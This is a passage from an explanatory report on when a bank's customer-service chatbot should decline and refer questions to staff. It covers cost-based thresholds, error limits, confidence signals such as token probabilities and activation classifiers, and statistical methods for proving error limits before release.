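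Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, propose a threshold that changes with the length of the queue. Their system refers a social media post only if the expected loss avoided outweighs the delay to other posts, which it estimates from the number already waiting. In simulations, this beat policies that ignored the queue. A bank's chatbot with such a threshold would answer a doubtful question at a busy time and refer the same question an hour later. Some variation may be acceptable for questions about card delivery, but it would be hard to justify for questions about repayment charges, so a bank that uses a changing threshold should set a minimum for it.

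Fraud teams also have limited capacity to review cases. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) argue that a constant cost per referral doesn't account for staff working different shifts and taking days off. Their method estimates how likely each analyst is to be right about each case, then assigns cases in batches without exceeding anyone's capacity. In tests with synthetic bank account applications and nine simulated analysts, it reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%.

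A bank also can't assume that a chatbot will let it employ fewer people. In the model in *Customer Service Operations* (2026), adding a chatbot doesn't necessarily reduce staffing, and the firm may do better to have its staff give fuller help to the customers who reach them.

### Duties without a price

Following Chow's rule can mean breaking the law. Suppose the fine for giving a forbidden answer is $5,000 and the firm has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being caught. The expected cost of answering is $5, less than the $8 cost of a referral, so under the rule the model should answer. But the firm has no right to break the law to save money, so it has to remove forbidden questions before it applies the rule. The 10,000 questions therefore don't include any.

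Questions the firm must answer can stay in the threshold calculation, as long as those the chatbot declines reach a person in time. If a dispute under Regulation E would wait behind 3,000 ordinary questions, the bank needs a separate queue for disputes, regardless of its effect on the average cost.

### Fixing an error limit or a referral budget instead

Many firms will find it hard to price an error. They can instead set the highest selective error rate they will accept and answer as many questions as possible within it, or fix the number of referrals and choose them to minimise errors. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, proved that both methods and Chow's cost rule lead to the same kind of policy, which ranks questions by expected error and declines those above some cut-off. The system may have to choose at random which questions to answer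 among those exactly on the cut-off.

A firm that sets an error limit or a referral budget without putting a price on errors still implies one. Say the bank sets an error limit of 1.5%. Its chatbot can then answer all the easy questions and half the medium ones, declining 20% of the total. A budget of 2,000 referrals produces the same result. Answering only half the medium questions makes sense only if answering and referring them cost the same. With staff who err 2% of the time, that happens when an error costs $267. The limit is therefore too low if the bank's committee thinks an error costs $200, and too high if it thinks an error costs $1,000.

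The methods give different results when the mix of questions changes. Under an error limit of 2%, the chatbot can answer all the easy and medium questions and about 35 of the hard ones. If the number of easy questions doubles, it can answer about 285 of the hard ones, because the extra right answers lower the average error rate. Customers with hard questions then get worse treatment because other people asked easy ones. A referral budget fails when there are more hard questions than the bank can refer. If the bank can refer 1,000 questions and the number of hard ones doubles to 2,000, the chatbot has to answer the other 1,000 and gets 300 of them wrong. The cost rule would refer every hard question in both cases, provided the bank had enough staff.

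| Method | What the firm fixes | What can go wrong | Where it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost rule | Prices of an error and a referral | The prices are wrong or leave someone out | Large numbers of ordinary questions, with enough staff |
| Error limit | Highest selective error rate | Easy questions hide errors on hard ones | Harms that are hard to price, with a separate limit for each kind of question |
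| Referral budget | Number of referrals | Hard questions exceed the budget | Short periods when the firm can't add staff |

*Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) also argues for a budget when nobody can price a referral and the constraint is how fast people can process them. For a bank's everyday questions, the cost rule is the best starting point because the firm has to state its assumptions to use it. An error limit for each kind of question helps guard against a bad estimate of *W*. The budget mostly reflects staffing. If the cost rule regularly produces more referrals than the budget allows, the bank should hire people or narrow the chatbot's scope before it lowers the threshold.

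### Choosing and recording the price

As with the threshold, the team that runs the chatbot shouldn't set *W* alone. The complaints team knows what errors have led to, and the product team knows how much money a typical customer has at stake. It would be reasonable for the business to propose a figure from that evidence, someone independent to challenge it, and the committee that accepts the bank's other operational risks to approve it. They could start by tracing 50 or 60 past errors to see what each cost the customer and the bank, including errors nobody complained about.

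The result will be a range of error costs, which is often enough to set the threshold. If staff err 2% of the time, the bank in the example should let the model answer the easy and medium questions as long as an error costs between about $29 and $267. The committee doesn't have to agree on $200, only that the true cost lies within that range.

The written record should include those switching points. For example, it might read, "*W* is $200, likely range $120 to $260, from 60 errors traced between January and June. *R* is $8. Staff error is 2%, from 400 graded replies. We will refer medium questions if *W* passes $267 or staff error falls below 1%." The decision is fairly safe with respect to *W* but less so with respect to staff error, because a rate based on eight mistakes has a wide margin of sampling error. The record should also name the person who approved the figures, list the questions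 excluded for legal reasons, and give a review date.

*Removable Defects* (2026) treats the threshold as an economic quantity, not an engineering constant, and calls a system badly built if nobody can adjust the threshold when costs change. Suppose the bank starts offering larger mortgages and *W* rises to $300. The threshold rises from 0.94 to just over 0.95, and the medium questions should now go to staff. If the threshold is a software setting, the bank can make that change the same day, provided it has enough staff to take 2,000 more questions a month.

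## Telling likely right answers from likely wrong ones

To apply its initial threshold of 0.94, the bank in the last example needs a confidence score for each draft answer. It can calculate the score from the model's token probabilities, ask the model for one, compare several replies to the same question, or train a separate classifier.

Few researchers have tested these signals in finance. Zhao, Sun and Xu (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Financial Foundation Models*, searched for work available up to July 2026 and found 24 studies with numerical results on financial data. Most of them checked answers against documents or made forecasts. Only two covered accounting, compliance or operations, a category that includes payments and claims.

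### Ranking and calibration

Suppose a bank's chatbot drafts ten answers, eight right and two wrong. One confidence signal gives every right answer 99% and both wrong ones 97%. It ranks the answers perfectly, but its average score is 98.6% when only 80% of the answers are right. With a threshold of 94%, the chatbot would send out both errors. A second signal gives all ten answers 80%. It is perfectly calibrated, but it can't help the bank choose which answers to withhold.

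Researchers usually measure ranking by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The first signal has an AUROC of 1, which is perfect, and the second has 0.5, which is no better than guessing. To measure calibration, researchers group answers by score and find the gap between each group's average score and the share of its answers that are right. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error, which is 18.6 percentage points for the first signal and zero for the second.

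Khanmohammadi, Kaur and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confidence Estimation for Financial Vision-Language Models in Chart and Document Understanding* that a threshold needs calibrated scores, because a cut-off of 0.8 controls errors only if answers scored 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. This is a good reason to test a threshold before using it. But a bank can use graded answers to find the threshold the first signal needs, even if it is 0.98, just as Gupta found that a score of 0.60 on IT tickets meant about 80% accuracy. The bank can't fix the second signal by adjusting the threshold.

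Their own results support looking at ranking first. They tested seven signals on five open models that answered questions about financial charts and documents. One signal had a calibration error of 33 points on English documents. Yet the best model could answer 53% of the questions using that signal, with a threshold tuned to keep errors below 20%. With the two best-calibrated signals, it could answer only 28% and 20%. A bank can correct poor calibration afterwards, though the correction may fail if customers start asking different kinds of questions.

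### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each one. A common signal is the geometric mean of these probabilities, which avoids giving long answers a low score merely because they are long:

score = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

This costs almost nothing, because the model calculates the probabilities anyway, but the bank can use it only if the model's supplier releases them.

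The score measures how predictable the wording was, which is only loosely related to whether the answer is true. Suppose the chatbot writes a ten-token sentence about an early repayment charge, giving nine tokens a probability of 0.99 and the percentage only 0.5. The sentence scores 0.92, which hides the uncertainty about the one figure the customer needs. Scoring that figure alone would give 0.5.

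Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) think the same dilution explains some of their results in *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*. They trained a small language model on about 1,000 sentences from US financial filings to pick out the names of people, organisations and places, then tested it on other filings, financial news and general-interest tweets. The table gives the AUROC of three signals on each type of text, and the range of their calibration errors.

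| Signal | Filings | News | Tweets | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole output | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 51–59 |
| Probability of the name alone | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 36–41 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 10–12 |

The signal that ranked best on filings ranked worst of the three on news and tweets, so a bank that tested only on familiar text could choose the wrong signal. An older kind of model that labels words instead of writing text dropped even more, from 0.92 on filings to 0.63 on news.

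In the same study, declining worked well when the text was familiar. Keeping only the 40% of filing sentences with the highest scores cut the share containing an error from 34% to below 2%. On news, the share fell from 59% to between 15% and 25%, but only when the model declined most sentences. About 95% of the tweets contained an error, and no signal separated out a useful group of correct ones.

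The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and general tweets are an extreme test for a model trained on filings, so a current model may do better. Still, a bank that sets its threshold using carefully written test questions could have a milder version of this problem when it receives hurried messages typed on phones. Zheng and colleagues suggest detecting unfamiliar text first and sending it straight to a person, but they haven't built the detector.

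### Asking the model about its answer

A bank can ask the model to state its confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. This works with any model and adds only a few tokens. Its main weakness is that some models give nearly every answer a very high score.

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six leading models 41 questions about an invented collection of financial documents, asking each question three times. When given only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol was right 83% of the time, but its confidence averaged 98.5. It reported confidence of 90 or more for all 123 answers, so having it decline to answer below 90 would not have prevented any of its errors.

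Anthropic's Fable 5 gave more useful scores. Its answers were right 95% of the time at scores of 90 or more, and 65% of the time at scores of 80 to 89. With a threshold of 90, it would have answered 97 of the 123 questions and cut its selective error rate from 11% to 5%. It would have withheld 18 right answers and 8 wrong ones.

These figures probably overstate the errors, because the automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong for their format, such as "$8.4M" when it expected "$8.4 million". When Sánchez hid the relevant documents among many others, 72% of the six models' wrong answers had a stated confidence of 80 or more. A provisional regrading reduced that to about 50%, which is still far too many for a bank to trust the stated confidence without testing it.

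Small models' stated confidence is less reliable. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), average stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above accuracy, and some replies contained no readable score. However, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which stated confidence outperformed token probabilities for models trained to follow instructions.

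*ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated. Larger models and longer reasoning generally helped, but newer models weren't always better.

Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, tries to make a model's stated confidence more useful by changing only the prompts. In the main version, Chain-of-Self-Questioning, the model first lists the facts it needs to answer the question. A second call asks for its confidence in each fact, from 0 to 1. If the average reaches the threshold, a third call writes an answer from the facts that scored high enough. Otherwise the system declines. For a question about an early repayment charge, the list might include the start date of the fixed rate, and a low score for that fact would show staff what to look up.

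Şenol tested the method on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a general test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. At a threshold of 0.90, eleven models answered an average of 87.6% of the questions, and wrong answers fell from 13.1% to 8.9% of all questions. Some of that drop came from answering fewer questions. The error rate among answered questions fell less, from 13.1% to 10.3%, and ordinary step-by-step prompting got 69% of the declined questions right. Moving the threshold from 0.50 to 0.80 changed the share of questions answered by less than one percentage point, so a bank would have little control over its decline rate in that range.

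When answering directly, eight of the eleven models scored between 89.0% and 89.2%, including GPT-5.5 and the much smaller Mistral 7B. Models this different rarely score so alike, so a fault in the test may be hiding differences between them.

Another method shows the model its own draft, asks whether the draft is true, and reads the probability the model gives to the word "True". This needs one short extra call and access to token probabilities. In the study by Khanmohammadi and colleagues, this signal was badly calibrated but worked well on English documents. It ranked answers best in 8 of 20 combinations of model and test, more than any other signal, and its AUROC was 0.65 to 0.77 with the models pooled.

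The probability that the models assigned to the word "True" was still above 0.8 for 35% to 47% of their wrong answers. When the models rated their answers instead, 87% to 94% of the wrong ones scored above 0.8. The probability was more informative than a rating, but a model that has learned something false may well label it "True". The five models answered only 35% to 61% of the questions correctly, so the results may differ for stronger models.

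### Agreement among repeated answers

If a model is unsure, its answer may change when the bank asks the same question again. Suppose the chatbot answers a question about an early repayment charge ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words. It gives a charge of 3% seven times, 2% twice and no charge once. The most common answer has 70% agreement.

Replies can differ in wording but mean the same thing. Semantic entropy deals with this by grouping them by meaning, so "3%" and "three per cent" count as one answer. If *p* is the share of replies in each group, the entropy is

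*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

This gives 0.80 for the ten replies. It would be zero if all ten agreed, and it rises as they spread across more answers.

Agreement works with any model, but it requires a lot of computation. Zheng and colleagues took five extra samples for each sentence, which used six times as much computation as a single answer. Their results above show that this gave much better calibration than token probabilities.

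A model can also make the same mistake every time. If the document search fetches the wrong document, all ten replies may quote the same wrong charge. Zheng and colleagues found that the highest level of agreement was misleading on news and tweets. The model would pick out a prominent capitalised word and mislabel it in all five samples.

Using models from several companies is only a partial remedy, because their errors overlap. In Sánchez's harder test, four or more of the six models failed on 47% of the questions that at least one model got wrong. The regrading reduced that to 14%, but the errors were still positively correlated. Agreement among six models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among six independent experts.

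### Classifiers trained on activations

As a model processes text, its layers produce large sets of numbers called activations. A classifier can learn which patterns in the activations tend to accompany wrong answers. The bank needs enough graded answers to train the classifier. It also needs access to the activations, which usually means running an open model itself.

The most detailed finance example is *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence* (Huang, Datla and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Capital One, a US bank. It describes a retrieval system that customer-support staff at a financial institution use to search about 8,500 documents. Staff rate the system's replies, and subject experts check a sample for correctness and completeness. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, writes each answer. The question, documents and answer then go through the model again, and a small neural network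 turns the model's activations for the answer into a confidence score.

The score had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.66 for token probabilities and 0.63 for a commercial model that the researchers had fine-tuned to check answers against documents. The percentages they published imply roughly these results for every 1,000 drafts:

| Threshold | Drafts shown | Wrong answers shown | Right answers withheld |
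|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 856 | 50 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 701 | 35 | 235 |
| 0.9 | 480 | 15 | 435 |

A threshold of 0.1 halves the errors and withholds about two right answers for each error it removes. Raising the threshold to 0.5 withholds about nine more right answers for each further error removed. The researchers highlight the 0.5 setting, at which 95% of the answers shown are right and the system withholds 30% of drafts. If an error cost $200 and a referral $12, as in the bank example, 0.9 would be the cheapest of the four settings, provided the firm had staff to handle the 52% of questions the system declined. Errors might cost less here, though, because trained staff see the answers before customers do.

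Speed matters too, because the customer waits while the system checks its answer. Reading activations from the 16th of the model's 32 layers worked about as well as reading them from the last layer, and took 127 milliseconds on average instead of 206.

Huang and colleagues don't give the size of their test set, and outsiders can't repeat the test because the data are confidential. They also assumed the document search had worked, although it put the right document among the first ten results only about 84% of the time. A bank that changes its language model may have to retrain the classifier.

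A classifier can help even when its training data look quite different from the bank's questions. Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained four classifiers on questions about ordinary photographs and applied them to financial charts and documents. The best two had calibration errors of 4 to 23 points, compared with 25 to 58 for methods that relied on the model's answers to prompts. But they ranked answers to document questions poorly, with an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.62.

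One of these classifiers learned by comparing activations for the real image with those for a blank one. On most of the tests, this helped it give lower scores to answers the model produced without using the chart. A bank could likewise compare activations with and without the customer's contract. If they barely change, the model may be answering from memory.

### Checking whether the documents suffice

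A confident answer is little use if the system has fetched the wrong document. Zhao and colleagues write that, for financial documents in general, a model's confidence or the agreement among its replies may flag a doubtful answer, but neither can establish that the evidence is valid. To answer a question about an early repayment charge, for example, the system needs the customer's own contract, in the version that applies on the repayment date.

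Ordinary software can check the account number, document type and date before the model drafts anything. A language model can then judge whether the text contains the fact needed to answer the question. After the draft is written, the system can compare each claim with the passage it cites. That comparison alone isn't enough, since a claim can match the general price list and still be wrong for the customer.

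Models sometimes answer without adequate evidence even when they have the option to decline. In a fact-checking study, Pavlíček and colleagues replaced the evidence for 300 claims with passages about other claims, and their systems still reached a verdict on 7% to 14% of the 300. Some of those verdicts may have been correct because of facts the model had memorized, but a bank can't rely on a model's memory for the terms of a private contract.

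Requiring stricter proof can produce too many declines. Pavlíček and colleagues also tested a procedure in which models had to quote their evidence, software checked that each quotation was real, and another model judged what the quotation established. When the proper evidence was available, this procedure declined almost half of the claims. It reached the correct verdict on 153 to 164 claims, compared with 186 for a single model with 9 billion parameters.

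### A second call that looks for contradictions

Sometimes the system has two facts that can't both be true. *Solving Versus Verifying* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) studied this with 91 invented US tax cases, plus 78 variants with a necessary number removed and 108 with a contradictory statement added. Six models had to return either the tax due or a null value, which counted as declining.

In one case, a married couple file their taxes separately and one spouse owes $6,621. The researchers added a contradictory sentence saying the couple file jointly, but GPT-5 mini still returned $6,621. The four models that were accurate on sound cases declined at most 15% of the contradictory ones and gave the original answer in 63–76% of them.

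The researchers then made a second call to the same model to check only whether the facts were sufficient and consistent. The possible outputs were that a fact was missing, that two facts conflicted, or that neither problem existed. If the check found a conflict, the system withheld the answer. The six models declined 70% to 83% of the contradictory cases with this check, compared with 0% to 43% without it. Accuracy on sound cases fell by 0 to 5.1 percentage points. The two calls can run at the same time, so the check mainly adds expense rather than delay.

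Asking the original question again was much less effective. Among the four accurate models, disagreement across three runs flagged only 11% to 35% of the contradictions. Most of the models ran with settings that reduce random variation, so repeating the question with more randomness might have caught more.

The second call was unreliable at detecting missing information. On sound cases, it reported a missing fact 80% of the time, often because the case didn't mention details such as age or itemised deductions. Sadowski and Chudziak therefore acted only on reported conflicts. A bank that declined whenever the model reported missing information could refuse most of the questions it was able to answer.

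Even a low rate of false alarms can matter when contradictions are rare. Kimi K2.5 caught 83% of the contradictory cases and wrongly flagged 4.4% of the sound ones. If 100 of a bank's 10,000 questions contained a contradiction, a check with those rates would catch 83 and wrongly flag about 436 others. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 80% with no false alarms, so the number of false alarms depends heavily on the choice of model. Instead of refusing to answer when a question is flagged, the bank could ask for clarification, such as "Your records show two repayment dates. Which is correct?"

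The check also caught some kinds of contradiction more reliably than others. The four accurate models caught 95% to 97% of conflicts over filing status but only 30% to 59% of those over dependants. Some of the conflicts over dependants weren't strict contradictions, because a child isn't always a dependant for tax purposes. Financial records contain many such cases, and a bank would need to test them with its own rules.

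### Choosing a signal

A bank can compare these signals by grading several hundred drafts and plotting a risk-coverage curve for each signal. It should do this separately for each important kind of question and set some drafts aside for a final check. It should usually choose the cheapest signal that ranks drafts well enough. It needs a further statistical test to show that errors will stay below a stated limit.

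Document and contradiction checks should remain separate from the general confidence score, so that a high token probability can't make up for a missing contract. Recording which check caused each decline helps the bank decide whether to fix the document search, correct a customer's records or change the threshold.

Combining several signals may work better than relying on one. *FinAbstain* (Torres, Cheng and Huang, 2026) proposes a market-forecasting system that combines disagreement among models, contradictions in the evidence and other signals. It reports 68.8% accuracy on the 72% of cases the system answers. However, the paper states that the values in its result tables and plots are simulated, so they are not evidence of the system's performance or of any benefit from combining signals.

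| Signal | Access needed | Expense | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probabilities from the supplier | Almost none | Predictable wording can hide a doubtful figure |
| Stated confidence | Any model | A few extra tokens | Scores often bunch near the top |
| Chain-of-Self-Questioning | Any model | Three or four calls | Relies on the model's own ratings and withholds many right answers |
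| Asking whether the answer is true | Probability of the word "True" | One short extra call | The model may confirm its own mistake |
| Agreement among replies | Any model | Several extra calls | Repeated mistakes look certain |
| Activation classifier | Model internals and graded answers | Training and usually a second pass | May need retraining when the model changes |
| Document check | Retrieved documents and customer records | Software checks and often an extra call | Strict checks can cause needless declines |
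| Contradiction check | Any model | One extra call | Misses subtle conflicts and can raise false alarms |

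## Proving an error limit before release

A bank that has chosen a confidence signal and a threshold can estimate its selective error rate by grading a sample of answers, but the estimate depends partly on luck. A chatbot that gets 2% of its answers wrong has a 13% chance of answering 100 questions without a mistake. To prove that the error rate is below a limit, the bank has to set the limit and a confidence level in advance, then grade enough answers to support the claim at that level.

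### How many answers to grade

Suppose the bank wants to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of the chatbot's answers are wrong. If the true error rate were exactly 1%, the chance of seeing 299 answers in a row without an error would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. So 299 error-free answers are enough. The 95% means that a chatbot with a true error rate of 1% or more would pass this test at most one time in 20. It isn't the probability that this chatbot is below the limit.

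If the graders find errors, the bank needs the full binomial formula. With *x* errors among *n* answers, the upper bound *b* is the solution of

Σ (from *j* = 0 to *x*) C(*n*, *j*) *b*ʲ (1 − *b*)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* answers out of *n*. In words, *b* is the error rate at which a sample would contain so few errors only 5% of the time. Statisticians call it the Clopper–Pearson bound. Five errors in 1,000 answers is an observed rate of 0.5%, but the bound is about 1.05%, so the chatbot fails. Four errors would give 0.91%, and it would pass.

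| Errors found | Answers needed to prove "below 1%" | Answers needed to prove "below 5%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 59 |
| 1 | 473 | 93 |
| 2 | 628 | 124 |
| 5 | 1,049 | 208 |

Only answered questions count. If the chatbot declines 20% of questions, the bank has to put 1,250 questions to it to get 1,000 answers.

The choice of formula matters when errors are rare. After 50 answers without an error, the usual margin of error, based on the normal curve, gives an upper limit of 0%, but the exact limit is 5.8%. *SIFT* (2026), which tests methods for checking a model's reasoning, warns that a result based on the normal approximation holds only for large samples and shouldn't be presented as a guarantee for all sample sizes.

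### Leaving room below the limit

In the earlier example, the bank's chatbot had a true error rate of 1% on its 7,000 easy questions. A test for "below 1%" is designed to fail such a system at least 95% of the time, so the chatbot would almost never pass, however many answers the bank graded. The bank has to set the limit higher than the error rate it expects, and the closer the two are, the more answers it has to grade. The table shows this chatbot's chance of passing.

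| Answers graded | Limit 1% | Limit 1.5% | Limit 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3% | 33% | 79% |
| 2,000 | 4% | 56% | 98% |
| 5,000 | 5% | 93% | Over 99% |

If two people each spend six minutes on every answer, grading 2,000 answers takes 400 hours and grading 5,000 takes 1,000 hours. A bank might reasonably accept a 2% limit to save grading time, provided it could defend that error rate to a customer. If the limit has to be 1% because of the harm errors would do to customers, the bank has to bring the true error rate well below 1% before it runs the test.

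### Choosing the threshold without spoiling the test

The binomial bound assumes that the bank fixed the threshold before it saw the sample. But teams often grade 1,000 drafts, try 20 thresholds on them and keep the one that looks best. Each threshold that is too low has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the 20 tests were independent, a bad system would have up to a 64% chance of passing at least one. Thresholds tried on a single sample share most of their answers, so the real figure is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

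Many teams skip the bound and pick the threshold at which the sample's own error rate falls just under the limit. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) tested this approach on synthetic data. With 200 graded examples and a 5% limit, the true error rate exceeded the limit in 49% to 73% of trials. Thresholds chosen with a proper bound never exceeded it on the same data, but at that limit they let the system answer almost nothing. Because the bound was corrected for 200 possible thresholds, a threshold needed at least 149 error-free answers to pass. Hoeffding's inequality, a cruder bound, would have required 1,520 error-free answers.

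Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, reduced the price of searching. Their algorithm tests only a few thresholds and divides the permitted chance of failure among them:

1. Sort the graded drafts by confidence score.
2. Take the base-2 logarithm of the number of drafts and round up. This is the number of thresholds to test. For 1,000 drafts it is 10, so an overall failure chance of 5% leaves 0.5% for each test.
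3. Set the threshold at the middle score, count the errors among the drafts at or above it, and calculate the binomial bound using 0.5% in place of 5%.
4. If the bound is below the limit, try a lower threshold, halfway into the remaining range. If not, try a higher one.
5. Repeat until all 10 tests are done.

With a 2% limit, the search might begin like this:

| Test | Drafts answered | Errors | Upper bound | Next threshold |
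|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 2 | 1.84% | Lower |
| 2 | 750 | 8 | 2.46% | Higher |
| 3 | 625 | 3 | 1.75% | Lower |
| 4 | 687 | 5 | 2.05% | Higher |

The remaining six tests would narrow the choice to between 625 and 687 drafts. Without the correction, the bound in the fourth test would have been 1.52% and that threshold would have passed. The algorithm returns the last threshold it tested and its bound, which may be above the limit, so the bank should use the last threshold that passed.

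Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this method on image recognition. On one standard set of small pictures, their model answered about 78% of the time, and they could guarantee with 99.9% confidence that its error rate when it answered would be below 1%. The error rate on new pictures was 0.92%. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies the method to identifying molecules.

The proof has a gap because it treats each threshold as fixed beforehand, while the algorithm uses the errors it has already counted to choose which threshold to test next. A bank can avoid the problem by writing down its list of thresholds before it grades anything. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) gives two ways to test such a list. The bank can divide the 5% equally among the thresholds, or it can start with the strictest threshold and work downwards, using the full 5% each time and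 stopping at the first failure. The second way is usually better for a chatbot, because the strictest threshold is normally the most likely to pass. But if only 100 answers clear that threshold, they are too few to prove a 1% limit even if all are correct, and the procedure stops there. The list should therefore begin at a threshold that leaves enough answers to grade.

*Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests a fixed list of 23 rules for releasing language models' answers to competition mathematics problems. About 4% of the 2,326 answers were wrong. Most of the rules depend on whether the model reached the same result again, and each was tested at a significance level of 5% divided by 23. At a 1.5% error limit, the chosen rules released 76% of answers on average, and the error rate on fresh data stayed below the limit in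 all 15 trials. At 0.5%, a rule passed in only 5 of the 15 trials, because a lower limit takes more data to prove. With 23 rules, each needs at least 406 error-free answers to prove 1.5% and 1,224 to prove 0.5%. The models' own confidence scores ranked answers better than chance, but no threshold on them passed at any limit tried.

The simplest remedy is for the bank to choose a threshold on one sample, in any way it likes, and test only that threshold on a second sample. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) includes a proof that this method needs no correction. It requires more grading, but it is easy to explain to a validator. If the chatbot fails, the bank needs a fresh sample for the next attempt, because rewriting the prompt and running the same 1,000 questions again is another way of searching for a lucky pass.

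### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods also set a threshold from graded examples, but most of them guarantee something different. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, set out the general version. For a chatbot, count a loss of 1 whenever it gives a wrong answer, and 0 when it answers correctly or declines. The bank then picks the lowest threshold at which

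(wrong answers released + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ limit

where *n* is the number of questions in the calibration sample, including those the chatbot declines. With 1,000 questions and a 1% limit, the bank can accept up to nine wrong answers. A binomial test on the same 1,000 questions would allow four.

The conformal rule is less strict because it only controls an average. If many banks each drew a calibration sample, used it to set a threshold and then received one new question, at most 1% of those questions would get a wrong answer on average. But a bank whose sample happened to contain unusually few errors could have an error rate well above 1% for as long as it kept its threshold. A validator approving one system will usually want the binomial guarantee, which limits the chance that this bank's threshold allows an error rate above 1%.

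The 1% is also a share of all questions, including those the model declines. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) applies the rule to language models, using agreement among repeated replies as the confidence signal, and its guarantee limits errors in the same way. A chatbot that answers 400 of 1,000 questions and gets nine wrong meets the 1% limit, because nine is 0.9% of all questions, but its selective error rate is 2.25%.

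The bank can't simply put the selective error rate into the formula, because the proof requires a loss that never increases as the threshold rises. Raising the threshold can't add wrong answers, but it increases the selective error rate if the answers it removes are wrong less often than the ones it keeps. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues showed that when a loss doesn't meet this requirement, the true loss can exceed the limit by almost any amount.

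Several papers from 2026 try to fix this. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, proves a limit on selective error with an added term for the threshold's instability. The term depends on how many places the threshold moves in the ranking when one graded example is removed. If the largest move averages five places in a sample of about 1,000, a 1% target becomes a guarantee of roughly 2%. The bank has to estimate that average from its own data, and *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this estimate has no general guarantee. The method in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) is proved only in the limit of ever larger samples. For a limit on selective error, a bank is still better off with the exact binomial test.

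All these methods assume that new questions resemble the calibration sample. The technical condition is exchangeability, which *MultiRisk* (2025) informally describes as every ordering of the data being equally likely. If someone shuffled the calibration questions together with next month's, no one should be able to tell which set each question came from. The binomial bound needs a slightly stronger assumption, that the questions are independent draws from the same source.

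### Fixing the decline rate first

A firm can also start from the decline rate and ask what accuracy it can promise. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) do this in two steps in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*.

The first step controls coverage. With 999 calibration questions and a target of answering 80%, the bank sorts the uncertainty scores from low to high and sets the threshold at the 800th. The model then answers a new question with a probability between 80% and 80.1%, averaged over calibration samples. The bank doesn't need to grade any answers for this step, because it depends only on the scores.

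The second step uses Bayes' rule to put a floor under the share of answers that are right:

share right ≥ (share of right drafts kept × share of all drafts right) / share of questions answered

If 90% of drafts are right and the threshold keeps 85% of those, the floor is 0.85 × 0.90 / 0.801, or about 95.5%. The 90% is the weak point, because Xu and colleagues take it from the calibration sample and treat it as the true accuracy. If 90 of 100 sampled drafts are right, the true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 84%, which would lower the floor. The accuracy floor is therefore closer to an estimate, though the coverage guarantee is sound under its assumptions.

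The "geometry" in the title refers to the confidence signal used by Xu and colleagues. They study the model's MLP blocks, the components that hold much of its factual knowledge. They measure how much these blocks contribute to the model's internal state, how far they turn it, and whether it ends up closer to states typical of right answers or wrong ones. Direction matters because turning the state can change the model's preferred next word, while stretching it does not. A trained classifier combines these measurements with the token probabilities.

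The tests of the signal covered three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and six general question sets, including trivia, science and school mathematics. On Gemma-3-4B, the signal's AUROC was 0.71 to 0.86, compared with 0.53 to 0.71 for token probabilities alone. It also gave the highest average share of right answers, 75%. One wrong answer in four is far too many for a bank, but these are small models answering from memory, so the improvement in AUROC is more informative than the accuracy.

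A program graded each answer by comparing it with the reference, and two OpenAI models rechecked the answers it had marked wrong. Nothing rechecked the answers it had marked right, so any wrong answers among them made the system look more accurate than it was. A statistical guarantee covers only what the grader counts as an error. The method also used 80% of the labelled questions to build the signal and only 10% for calibration, which would be expensive for a bank that has to label its own questions.

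### Sampling questions and grading answers

The bank should draw the sample at random from customers' real questions. Before release, it can take these questions from customers' chats with staff, or from a pilot in which staff check each of the model's replies before sending it.

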